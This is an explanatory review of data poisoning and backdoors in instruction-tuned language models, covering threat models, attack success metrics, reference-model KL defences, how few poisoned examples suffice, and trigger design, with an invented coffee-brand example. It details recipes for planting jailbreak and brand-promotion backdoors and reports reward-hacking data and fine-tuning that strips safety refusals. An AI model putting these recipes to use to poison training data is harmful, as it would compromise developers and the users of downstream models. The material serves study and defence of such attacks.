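# Poisoned instruction-tuning data with and without triggers, and how losses that match a reference model reduce its effect

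## Instruction tuning, poisoned examples and how attacks are measured

In a data poisoning attack, someone plants or alters training examples so that the finished machine-learning model misbehaves in a way they have chosen. Instruction tuning, the stage of training that turns a language model able to continue text into one that follows requests, is a convenient target because the data often come from many outside contributors. The misbehaviour may appear only when the input contains a planted signal, called a trigger, or it may appear in ordinary use. One family of defences changes the training objective by adding a penalty that grows as the model's behaviour departs from that of a trusted earlier version.

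### Supervised fine-tuning

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. A pretrained model is often poor at doing what a user asks. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it further on pairs of instructions and responses, teaching it to reproduce the responses. Instruction tuning is the main form of SFT, and early instruction-following models such as InstructGPT and Alpaca depended on large sets of these pairs.

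Suppose the training set holds $N$ pairs, and pair $i$ consists of an instruction $x_i$ and a response $y_i$ that is $T_i$ tokens long. The token-level cross-entropy loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log \pi_\theta\left(y_{i,t} \mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $y_{i,t}$ for the $t$-th token of the response, and $y_{i,<t}$ for the response tokens before it. The expression $\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token, given the instruction and the correct response so far. The logarithm is natural, and the fraction in front turns the sum into an average per token. A correct token that the model assigns a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, while one assigned 0.01 adds about 4.6.

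Training changes $\theta$ in small steps that lower this average, which makes the given responses more probable. The formula does not depend on whether a response is true, useful or safe, or on who wrote it. A poisoned example is one that an attacker has inserted or altered to change what the model learns. It counts the same as any other example in the average, and its loss starts out high if the model would rarely have written its response.

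### What the attacker controls

The attacker can add some examples to the training set or alter some existing ones. The developer still controls the loss, the weights and the rest of the data, and so can change the loss to defend against poisoning without knowing which examples are bad.

Other studies assume the attacker has more access. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), sorts attackers by what they can access. Some can inject training data but have no access to the model's weights, which is the most common assumption in the literature. Others can read and edit the weights, publish a tampered adapter (a small set of add-on weights), or upload data to a commercial fine-tuning service and observe the outputs. *On the Privacy of LLMs*, by Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), for example, assumes an attacker with white-box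 access during training, meaning a view of the model's internals. It reports consistently high success for backdoor attacks, but results from that setting are weak evidence about an attacker who can only submit examples.

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical data-only attacker, who places 50 to 500 poisoned examples in a much larger pool and has no access to the victim's weights. The paper considers two levels of stealth. If the developer uses user data without reading it, the attacker can rely on "dirty-label" examples, which may have wrong answers. "Clean-label" examples must have correct answers, so a human checker finds nothing to reject.

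Malicious intent is part of this threat model, but not every definition of poisoning requires it. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, also count accidentally introducing biased data as poisoning. When they fine-tuned a model on a limited dataset, it seemed improved but had significant bias.

### How poisoned examples get in

Few developers write all their instruction data themselves. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) lists the usual sources as combinations of existing datasets, text generated by other language models, and collections curated by hand. Human-annotated and open-source data are the most exposed to poisoning. Wan and colleagues gave three examples that were current in 2023. Google's FLAN-PaLM drew on more than a thousand open-source datasets, OpenAI used prompts that customers had submitted through its interface,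 and the academic collection Super-NaturalInstructions encouraged anyone to contribute. In any of these settings, an attacker could submit poisoned examples through an ordinary account, without breaking into a system.

Developers often train agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) on recordings of earlier runs. A recording can contain the text of a web page that the agent visited, so an attacker who writes that page can place text in the training data without submitting a dataset.

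Microsoft's *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) discusses this kind of risk for coding agents, which can be attacked through the post-training supply chain. Post-training is all training after pretraining, including SFT, and its supply chain is the datasets and models that developers obtain from others. The paper discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can trigger remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on someone else's machine. A coding agent may execute a poisoned response that a chatbot would only display as text.

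The two routes call for different defences. The threat model above covers a poisoned dataset but not a poisoned checkpoint, because the attacker has shaped the checkpoint's weights before the developer's own training begins. If the developer uses that checkpoint as the trusted reference, the reference is itself poisoned.

### Poisoning with a trigger and without one

The seller of an imaginary coffee brand, Norvale, wants a cooking assistant to recommend it. In the first version of the attack, the poisoned examples are coffee questions that contain the code word "lighthouse", each with a response that praises Norvale. Coffee questions without the code word have ordinary answers. After training, the assistant recommends Norvale when "lighthouse" appears in the question and otherwise gives normal advice. This attack is a trigger-based backdoor, and the code word is its trigger.

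In the second version, the seller leaves out the code word. The poisoned examples are everyday coffee questions with responses that praise Norvale, and the assistant learns to recommend it to everybody. This is trigger-free poisoning, since the effect appears on ordinary inputs with no planted signal. Some papers call the result a trigger-free backdoor, which is an awkward name because the effect isn't hidden.

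Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a triggered backdoor as a learned conditional instruction to do what the attacker chose when a particular phrase appears. Such a model behaves normally under almost all conditions, so a developer who tests it on typical questions will probably see nothing wrong. The condition can be broader than a single odd word. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) covers experiments in which the trigger was a style of writing, such as biblical phrasing, and others in which the attacker changed only the instruction, not the response. Li and colleagues therefore treat triggers as a class of conditional patterns.

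Their survey divides poisoning in nearly the same way, except that it contrasts the triggered backdoor with "safety alignment drift", a broad departure from the model's original safety policy that needs no trigger. An attacker can cause drift, but in their own tests purely benign fine-tuning samples also weakened the safety training of instruction-tuned models. Misbehaviour on ordinary inputs after fine-tuning is therefore not proof of an attack. The two categories can also overlap, because one poisoned dataset can both implant a backdoor and shift the model's behaviour on inputs without the trigger.

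### Poisoning rate, attack success rate and clean attack success rate

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned, so 50 poisoned pairs in a set of 5,000 is a rate of 1%. Papers sometimes report the rate and sometimes the count, and the two can give very different impressions. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) points out that instruction datasets are small compared with pretraining corpora. The same number of poisoned examples therefore makes up a far larger share of an instruction dataset.

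Poisoning rates from different stages of training are hard to compare for the same reason. A rate of 0.1% is five examples in an instruction set of 5,000 pairs but a great deal of text in a pretraining corpus. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained Qwen3 models from scratch on a corpus of which 0.1% was poisoned, then turned them into command-line agents with clean data. The largest, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command on roughly 92% of triggered inputs and behaved normally on clean ones.

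That 92% is an attack success rate (ASR): the share of test inputs on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour. For a triggered attack, the test inputs contain the trigger. Clean ASR is the same share measured on inputs without it. In symbols, if $B$ is the event that the model shows the behaviour, then

$$\text{ASR} = P(B \mid \text{trigger present}), \qquad \text{clean ASR} = P(B \mid \text{trigger absent})$$

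A report that gives only the ASR can make a broadly damaged model look identical to one with a backdoor. Suppose a tester asks each of two poisoned assistants 100 coffee questions with "lighthouse" and 100 without it. Both recommend Norvale in 90 of their responses to the questions with the code word, so both have an ASR of 90%. On the questions without it, the first assistant recommends Norvale 80 times and the second twice. The code word adds only 10 percentage points to the first assistant's rate, so that model is broadly damaged, and anyone who asks it about coffee will soon notice. The code word adds 88 points to the second assistant's rate, which indicates a backdoor.

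Evaluating a defence also requires comparing ASR on triggered and clean inputs. Cutting triggered ASR from 90% to 40% is useful if clean ASR stays near 2%, but much less useful if clean ASR has risen to 40%. Trigger-free poisoning has no triggered set to compare with, so ASR is the rate on ordinary inputs. The natural comparison is then a model fine-tuned on the same data without the poison, since even an unpoisoned model will sometimes mention a popular brand.

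### The first demonstrations, in 2023

Wan and colleagues reported in May 2023 that about a hundred poisoned examples could make a model produce a chosen behaviour in response to a chosen phrase, even on tasks the attacker had not poisoned. A month later, *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* introduced AutoPoison, which targets open-ended question answering and does not depend on a trigger.

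The first study used older models, versions of Google's T5 with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. In the main experiment, the training data came from ten classification datasets of about 500 examples each, so a hundred poisoned examples were roughly 2% of the total. The trigger was the name of a film character. The test measured how often the model labelled negative texts containing the name as positive, across thirteen other classification tasks. The rate was 92.8% with a hundred dirty-label examples and 55.6% with a hundred clean-label examples. Accuracy on regular test data did not fall.

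A second experiment, in which the trigger was meant to ruin the output on any task, shows why the unpoisoned comparison is needed. Inserting the trigger phrase into a test question can make the stored correct answer wrong, so even a clean model scored 8.1 points lower on the altered questions. When the attackers concentrated their examples in two training tasks, the poisoned model's score fell by 10.6 points, only 2.5 more than the clean model's, so the poisoning had little effect. Spreading the same number of examples over more tasks produced far larger drops.

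Wan and colleagues also found that the models learned the poisoned examples more slowly than the ordinary ones. Training for two passes through the data instead of ten reduced the attack's success rate from 92.8% to 21.4% and lowered validation accuracy by 4.5%. Discarding the 6.3% of training examples with the highest loss removed half of the poisoned ones. After retraining, the attack's success rate was 35.2% and validation accuracy was 3.0% lower. Both remedies limit what the model can learn from unusual examples.

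The 2023 experiments gave mixed results on how model size affects vulnerability. In the classification experiment, the 3-billion-parameter model was more than twice as vulnerable as the smallest one, but in the any-task experiment the largest model was the least vulnerable. In later work, Zhang found that ASR rose with size between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, while Li and colleagues, who ran a range of fine-tuning attacks under one protocol, found that effectiveness varied greatly between models and did not rise steadily with scale.

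### The reference model and KL divergence

To measure attack success rate (ASR), a tester must know what behaviour to look for. A developer who suspects poisoning usually does not know this, but does have a copy of the model from before fine-tuning. A reference model is a model with frozen weights, usually that copy, whose behaviour serves as the standard. During training, the developer can run both models and compare the probabilities they give to each possible next token. The loss can then include a penalty for differing from the reference model's probabilities.

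The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same outcomes $a$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose a response about coffee has just two possible outcomes, naming Norvale or not naming it. The reference model names it 1% of the time. The backdoored assistant, on a question that contains "lighthouse", names it 90% of the time. With the fine-tuned model first, the divergence is

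$$0.9 \log \frac{0.9}{0.01} + 0.1 \log \frac{0.1}{0.99} \approx 3.82$$

With the reference model first, it is

$$0.01 \log \frac{0.01}{0.9} + 0.99 \log \frac{0.99}{0.1} \approx 2.22$$

The order matters because the first distribution supplies the weights in the average. If the fine-tuned model comes first, the value is large when that model often produces outcomes the reference model almost never produces. The value is large in the other order when the fine-tuned model has nearly stopped producing outcomes that are common in the reference model. In a real language model, the outcomes are the many thousands of tokens in the vocabulary, and the comparison repeats at every position in the response.

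The choice of inputs matters even more than the order. On questions without the code word, the backdoored assistant names Norvale 2% of the time, compared with 1% for the reference model, and the divergence (fine-tuned model first) is about 0.004. The broadly damaged assistant names the brand 80% of the time on the same questions, and its divergence is about 3.19. A developer who measured divergence only on ordinary questions would easily detect the damaged model but judge the backdoored one nearly unchanged.

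## How a few poisoned examples change what a model learns

### From an unexpected response to changed weights

At each step of fine-tuning, the training program computes the gradient of the average loss on a batch of examples. The gradient gives the direction of weight change that would raise the loss fastest, so the program moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. An example can affect the finished model only through these gradients. A poisoned example therefore has the most effect when its gradient is large and few other examples have opposing gradients.

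Its gradient is large because its response is unexpected. At every position in the response, the model computes a score $z_k$ for each token $k$ in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. If the training response has token $y$ at that position, the loss there is $-\log p_y$, and its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_y} = -(1-p_y), \qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad (k \neq y)$$

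Training pushes the score of the token $y$ up with a strength of $1-p_y$ and pushes the other tokens' scores down. The push is 0.1 if the model already gave $y$ a probability of 0.9, but 0.99, about ten times as strong, if that probability was 0.01.

*Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss* (2024) makes a similar point about models that write code. It describes the gradient for a poisoned token as exceedingly large because it involves dividing by a near-zero probability. That is true of the derivative with respect to the probability, which is $-1/p_y$. But the derivative with respect to a score never exceeds 1 in size, because the conversion from scores to probabilities cancels the division. Poisoned tokens have larger gradients than ordinary tokens mostly because the gradients for ordinary tokens shrink towards zero as the model learns to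 predict them.

Poisoned examples may have little combined effect even when each one produces a large gradient. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks on image classifiers, recorded gradients during training. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the gradients of the poisoned examples were large and consistent with one another, but there were too few of them to dominate the updates.

Ordinary examples require thousands of different responses, while the poisoned examples in a typical backdoor attack all teach the same link between a trigger and the attacker's response. Makhlouf and colleagues point out that a trigger almost never occurs in natural data. The easiest way to lower the loss on the poisoned examples is therefore a shortcut that produces the attacker's response whenever the trigger appears, whatever else the input contains. They write the training loss as the sum of a clean term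 and a backdoor term. The shortcut lowers the backdoor term and barely affects the clean term, because the clean examples lack the trigger. Their training data contrasted 400 harmful requests that contained the trigger and had compliant answers with 400 that lacked it and had refusals. The attack success rate in four older models ranged from 85.7% to 95.2%.

Models learn the shortcut at varying speeds. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), the loss on poisoned examples fell much faster than the loss on clean ones for all nine attacks tested, and fastest for the strongest attacks. *BackdoorBench* found the same in most cases, but with one simple attack the loss on poisoned examples sometimes fell more slowly, and the backdoor still worked in the end. Wan and colleagues also found that models learned poisoned examples more slowly in instruction tuning. A defence that flags examples learned unusually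 fast will miss such cases.

### The first tokens change most

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tracked the loss and gradient token by token while fine-tuning undid the safety training of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model Meta released in 2023. They fine-tuned it on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, in batches of 64, and used GPT-4 to judge its responses to 330 other harmful instructions. The share judged harmful rose from 1.5% before fine-tuning to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. By then, the model had seen each training example at most four times.

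The loss and its gradient were much larger at the first few tokens of the training answers than at later ones. After a few steps, the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original was also concentrated there. The original model began 96.1% of its responses to the test instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", so the opening of a compliant answer was very improbable. Once a harmful answer was under way, the original model already gave its later tokens a fair probability, so there was less to learn.

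Another experiment in the paper confirms that the opening of a response strongly affects whether the model refuses. The version of Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started its responses with a short refusal phrase and let it continue, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. If a few opening tokens largely determine whether a model refuses, a few gradient steps on those tokens can undo the refusal. Qi and colleagues then designed a training loss that constrains the first tokens most tightly.

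Every training example in this experiment was harmful, so there were no harmless examples to counteract them. The six steps show how little has to change inside the model, but not how many poisoned examples an attacker would need in a large, mostly clean dataset.

### A model with one decision

Since the opening tokens work much like a choice between refusing and complying, it is reasonable to simplify fine-tuning to the learning of one decision. Suppose that every response is either good or bad, and take a group of training inputs that the model cannot tell apart. A share $\rho$ of the examples in this group has the bad response. The model has to give all inputs in the group the same probability $p$ of a bad response, and its average cross-entropy loss on them is

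$$\ell(p) = -\rho \log p - (1-\rho)\log(1-p)$$

The derivative is

$$\ell'(p) = -\frac{\rho}{p} + \frac{1-\rho}{1-p}$$

which is zero only at $p = \rho$. Below that value the bad examples pull harder, and above it the good ones do. A fully trained model therefore gives the bad response with probability $\rho$. If it samples its responses at random from its probabilities, ASR in the group is also $\rho$. If it always picks the likelier response, ASR is zero when $\rho$ is below one half and 100% when $\rho$ is above it.

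This result depends on the share of bad responses among inputs that look alike to the model, not on the poisoning rate of the whole dataset. A trigger changes which inputs look alike. Suppose a dataset of 5,000 examples includes 500 coffee questions, 50 of which are poisoned examples placed by the Norvale seller. Without a code word, the coffee questions form one group with $\rho = 50/500$, so the assistant recommends Norvale 10% of the time. If all 50 poisoned examples contain the code word "lighthouse", they form their own group with $\rho = 1$, and the other 450 coffee questions form a group with $\rho = 0$.

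If the developer adds 4,500 ordinary coffee questions, the poisoned share of the coffee examples in the trigger-free attack falls to $50/5{,}000$, or 1%. The seller would need hundreds more poisoned examples to restore it to 10%. The triggered attack is unaffected because none of the new questions contains "lighthouse". It needs few poisoned examples because no clean examples contain the code word.

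In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that fits both predictions. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from 2025, on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice. They then asked it 56 open-ended questions and had another model judge which responses were misaligned, meaning harmful or ill-intentioned. When they trained on the risky advice alone, without a trigger, 19% to 25% of the responses were misaligned. When they added 30,000 ordinary instruction examples, the rate was 3.4% to 6.4%, close to the original model's 4.8%. When they also added a trigger to the 1,500 risky examples, the rate was 49% to 54% on prompts with the trigger and at most 5.4% on prompts without it.

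The trigger in those runs was a line describing the assistant as malicious, and its meaning may have made the attack easier. A meaningless tag also worked, at 39% to 44%, though that attack used 6,000 poisoned examples.

The one-decision model omits several features of real training. A real network uses the same weights for all inputs, so what it learns from one group affects its behavior on others. Training usually stops long before the loss reaches its minimum, so the result also depends on the starting weights and the number of steps. The one-decision model also treats the network as already able to detect the trigger. Taken literally, it implies that a single triggered example is enough, because $\rho$ is 1 in a group of one, but experiments have found that attackers need more.

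### Count or share

Researchers long described poisoning attacks by the poisoning rate because they assumed that more clean data would weaken the poison's effect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied the number of poisoned examples and the amount of clean data separately. In the main fine-tuning experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase followed them. Each training set contained ordinary instructions, harmful requests with the trigger and a compliant answer, and an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, each paired with a refusal. They trained on each example once, in random order.

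The attack success rate (ASR) rose with the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The backdoors were also specific to their triggers. One model, trained on a set of 1,000 examples that included 100 poisoned ones, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and none of those without it. When a similar-looking phrase replaced the trigger, the model refused 93% of the time.

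This design alone does not fully test dilution. There were always as many refusals as poisoned examples, and the data that grew a hundredfold were harmless instructions, which do little to counteract what the model learns about harmful requests. To address this, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when a question ended with the trigger. All the clean examples were questions of the same kind with English answers. In sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest.

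Dataset size did have a slight effect. For the Llama runs, an automated search for a formula produced

$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the training set and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples. For a fixed ASR, $\beta$ grows in line with $\log \log n$, which is extremely slow. By this formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 training examples raises the number an attacker needs by about three. Souly and colleagues warn that many formulas would fit the same data, so the exact form means little.

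An attacker needs dozens of examples, rather than the one implied by the one-decision model, likely because training is incomplete. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, the number of poisoned examples that GPT-3.5 Turbo needed to pass 80% fell from 90 to 20. In a language-switching attack during the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, they also found that packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made each one less effective. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, and crowded batches use up the poisoned examples in fewer steps.

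The order of the data also mattered, although the one-decision model doesn't account for it. Attacks worked best when the poisoned examples were spread through the Llama training set. If they all came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards reduced ASR to nearly zero. When they all came last, 100 poisoned examples worked well but 20 did not, even though 20 could succeed at the beginning. The researchers have no good explanation for this.

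The number of poisoned documents needed also stayed constant across model sizes when models were pretrained from scratch. With 250 poisoned documents, models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters all learned to produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 documents were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Other fine-tuning studies found thresholds of a similar size. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) used poisoned examples that paired a harmful request and a trigger word with only the reply "Sure". ASR on new triggered requests levelled off beyond about 50 poisoned examples, in training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and in Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. It reached about 80% at most, while GPT-3.5 tended to reply "Sure" and stop. This is consistent with the findings of Qi and colleagues, since one compliant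 opening word was often enough for the Llama models to go on to give a harmful answer.

In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger was the length of the input, 90 poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate of 91%. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which trained only adapters, found a detectable effect with 15 poisoned examples that leveled off at 50.

The number of poisoned examples needed varies, so 50 or 250 will not always be enough. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a tool-using agent. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the model learned the backdoor, with no success below 750, and clean data kept the behaviour specific to its trigger. Some attacks need far more. In Zhang's pretraining experiments, the finished agent ran the attacker's command on at most 1.4% of triggered prompts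 with either 2,500 or 50,000 poisoned documents, even with 32 attempts at each prompt. That version of the attack was weak in any case, reaching 20% to 24% after later training stages at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, and each rate had only one training run.

The effect of poisoning also depends on which poisoned examples are used. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) kept the model, the clean data, the trigger, the target behaviour and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and varied only the choice of poisoned examples. The attack success rate on LLaMA-3-8B ranged from 3% to 80%. Most tests use randomly selected examples, so they can badly underestimate what a careful attacker would achieve with the same number.

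*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a theoretical reason why a tiny share of poisoned examples can be enough. The paper solves a small classification problem exactly. An attacker takes a share $\pi$ of one class, shifts those points by a distance $\alpha$ (the trigger strength) in a trigger direction, and gives them the wrong label. A linear classifier detects only the shift in the average, so the trigger strength needed for a given ASR grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$. A network that can learn a new feature builds a detector for the trigger direction, so the strength needed grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$. If the attacker's share falls to a hundredth of its original value, the trigger must be ten times as strong for the linear classifier but only about three times as strong for the feature-learning network. The problem is far simpler than language modelling, though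 the paper reports the same gap in networks trained on standard image datasets.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

In all of these experiments, clean data either weakened the attack or made little difference. In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues reported cases in which poisoned examples had almost no effect until they were mixed with clean ones. They call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

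The clearest case builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 number lists that Qwen3-8B had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

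Extra training time does not explain the change. Training on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the full mixture produced no German responses, and training on only 100,000 poisoned lists produced them at most 4% of the time. The German responses also required the name, and they disappeared in all nine settings when the researchers removed all names from the data.

A more worrying experiment used examples of reward hacking, in which an assistant exploits the stated grading criterion instead of doing the task well. Each of these examples began with an inoculation prompt, an instruction that openly asks for this behaviour. Developers use such prompts hoping that the model will then behave badly only when told to. The clean examples were the original model's own answers to similar tasks, given under a normal assistant prompt. Every training set had 970 examples, so all runs took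 the same number of steps.

After training on poisoned examples alone, about 7% of the model's responses to general questions under the inoculation prompt were misaligned, compared with 4% for the original model. When 20% of the examples were poisoned and the rest clean, the rate was about 16%. Under the normal assistant prompt, it stayed near 4%. The higher figures are slightly exaggerated because they come from the best of five checkpoints in each run. Models trained only on clean data reached 5.4% by the same method.

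The clean data had the greatest effect when they resembled the poisoned data. The rate in the same experiment was 9.7% when general instructions from the Alpaca dataset replaced the matched answers, and 6.0% when mathematics problems replaced them. In the number-list experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions removed the German entirely.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the training task (continuing a list of numbers, say) and the trigger, so either could account for the trait. Let $b_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{trig}}$ be the parts of the trait that the fitted model attributes to each, with the full trait set to 1. On average, the fit minimises

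$$n_p\,(1 - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}})^2 + q\,n_c\, b_{\text{task}}^2 + a\, b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\, b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

The first term is the error on $n_p$ poisoned examples. The second is the error on $n_c$ clean examples, which show the task without the trait. The value of $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a perfect match. The last two terms penalise changes to the original model. The constant $a$ is much smaller than $c$. This assumes that the task is a far more prominent feature than a name, so a small change in the weights attached to the task has a large effect.

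With no clean data, the fit attributes nearly all of the trait to the task, because that is cheaper. The test questions do not involve number lists, so almost nothing shows. Matched clean examples make that attribution expensive, and the trait shifts to the trigger. Solving for the trigger's part gives

$$L = b_{\text{trig}} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$. For 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is 0.03 with no clean data or with unrelated clean data. It rises to 0.63 with 5,000 perfectly matched clean examples and to 0.76 with 100,000. No amount of clean data can raise $L$ above $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, where $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples. For 100 poisoned examples, this limit is 0.06.

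This fills a gap in the one-decision model, in which the network already separates triggered inputs from the rest. In a set of only poisoned examples, $\rho$ is 1 everywhere and the trigger doesn't distinguish any example from the others. Clean examples of the same kind provide the contrast. The refusals in the experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Makhlouf and colleagues probably provided it too.

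The regression model implies that poisoned examples alone should never work, but 50,000 or more of them taught Gemma-3-4b-it, the other language model in the study, to answer Michael in German. The regression model also has no batches, so it can't explain the effect of batch size. With 500 poisoned lists and batches of 128, adding clean lists beyond about 50,000 weakened the backdoor again, as the average batch came to hold less than one poisoned example. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the backdoor survived 400,000 clean ones. One poisoned example per batch can't be a general minimum, though, because Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo with a batch size of one and succeeded with fewer than 100 poisoned examples among 100,000. The German was plainly visible in their poisoned answers, which probably made it much easier to learn.

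No one knows how common the effect is outside these experiments. The language models had only 4 and 8 billion parameters, the researchers built the datasets to contain a clean contrast, and nearly all runs trained small adapters instead of the full weights. The researchers found the same pattern in a small image classifier, where adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5% on digits that had never been poisoned. They found no such effect with the risky financial advice, where as few as 200 triggered examples worked without any clean data. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by fine-tuning on it alone would catch that attack but miss the one using 5,000 number lists, because training on those lists alone produced no German.

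## Backdoors that wait for a trigger

A model with a triggered backdoor has learned a rule with an exception: respond normally unless the trigger appears. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, define such a backdoor by two conditions:

$$P(B \mid c \oplus s) \ge \alpha, \qquad P(B \mid c) \le \lambda, \qquad \alpha \gg \lambda$$

Here $c$ is the kind of prompt the attacker cares about, $c \oplus s$ is the same prompt with the trigger $s$ added, and $B$ is again the attacker's behaviour. The two probabilities are the ASR and the clean ASR, measured only on prompts where the behaviour could occur.

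A jailbreak backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse, so clean ASR (the attack success rate without the trigger) should be measured on harmful requests. On gardening questions it would be zero even if the model complied with every harmful request. When Shen and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a one-word trigger, the model complied with 79.4% of harmful requests that contained the word and 14.5% of those that didn't.

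### Why attackers add matching clean examples

When a model is trained only on poisoned examples, little in the data teaches it to tie the behaviour to the trigger, which is probably why clean examples strengthened the backdoor in the number-list experiments. Attackers therefore add similar requests without the trigger, each with the normal response. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models. Each training set contained instructions with the trigger and the attacker's response, similar instructions with no trigger and a normal response, and ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general ability. For the jailbreak attacks, the matching clean examples were harmful requests with refusals.

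Whether an attacker has to supply these examples depends on the target. The Norvale seller can probably rely on ordinary coffee questions already in the dataset. An ordinary instruction set may contain few harmful requests, so someone planting a jailbreak may have to write the refusals too. The training data for the one-word trigger above had 1,000 triggered harmful requests and 9,000 ordinary instructions but no matching refusals, and their absence may explain part of the 14.5%.

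Clean examples can also make the trigger more exact. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes an early version in which researchers inserted fragments of the trigger into clean examples without changing their labels, so that a fragment alone would not set off the backdoor. Shen and colleagues tested a later attack with a four-word trigger. Its data had 2,000 examples with the full trigger and 2,000 that contained only part of it and were all paired with refusals. In one of the ToxScreen attacks, the clean prompts gave the year as 2026 and the poisoned ones as 2027, so the model had to tell the years apart by a single digit.

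Even with matching examples, a backdoor can affect a model's behavior when the trigger is absent. The strongest jailbreak backdoor that Hughes and colleagues planted in Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 82% with the trigger and 23% without it. In Gemma-3-12B, the rates were 79% and 45%.

### What the model has to recognise

A backdoor can fire by accident because the trigger appears in ordinary text, or because the model reacts to something that only resembles the trigger. An attacker can make the first unlikely by choosing an unusual trigger, but the second depends on what the model learned.

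A rare word is the oldest choice of trigger, and models learn it reliably. *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared several triggers on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all poisoned to recommend a particular brand. With 200 poisoned examples (a 20% poisoning rate), the rare-word trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of 94% to 95%. With 10 examples (a 1% poisoning rate), its ASR ranged from 30% to 60%.

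A rare trigger word almost never occurs by chance, but other words can also set off the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens in the trigger's position. In the Llama-3.1-8B jailbreak model, the real trigger worked 97% of the time and the median random token 53%. In a version of Qwen3-4B poisoned to label harmful messages as safe, 97% of the random tokens flipped the label. Yet the strongest backdoor of that type in Qwen3-4B fired on only 1% of prompts when nothing was added. This may be because the clean examples had nothing in the trigger's position, so the model could fit the data by reacting to any token there. In a separate set of attacks, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that substitute words set off the behaviour, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

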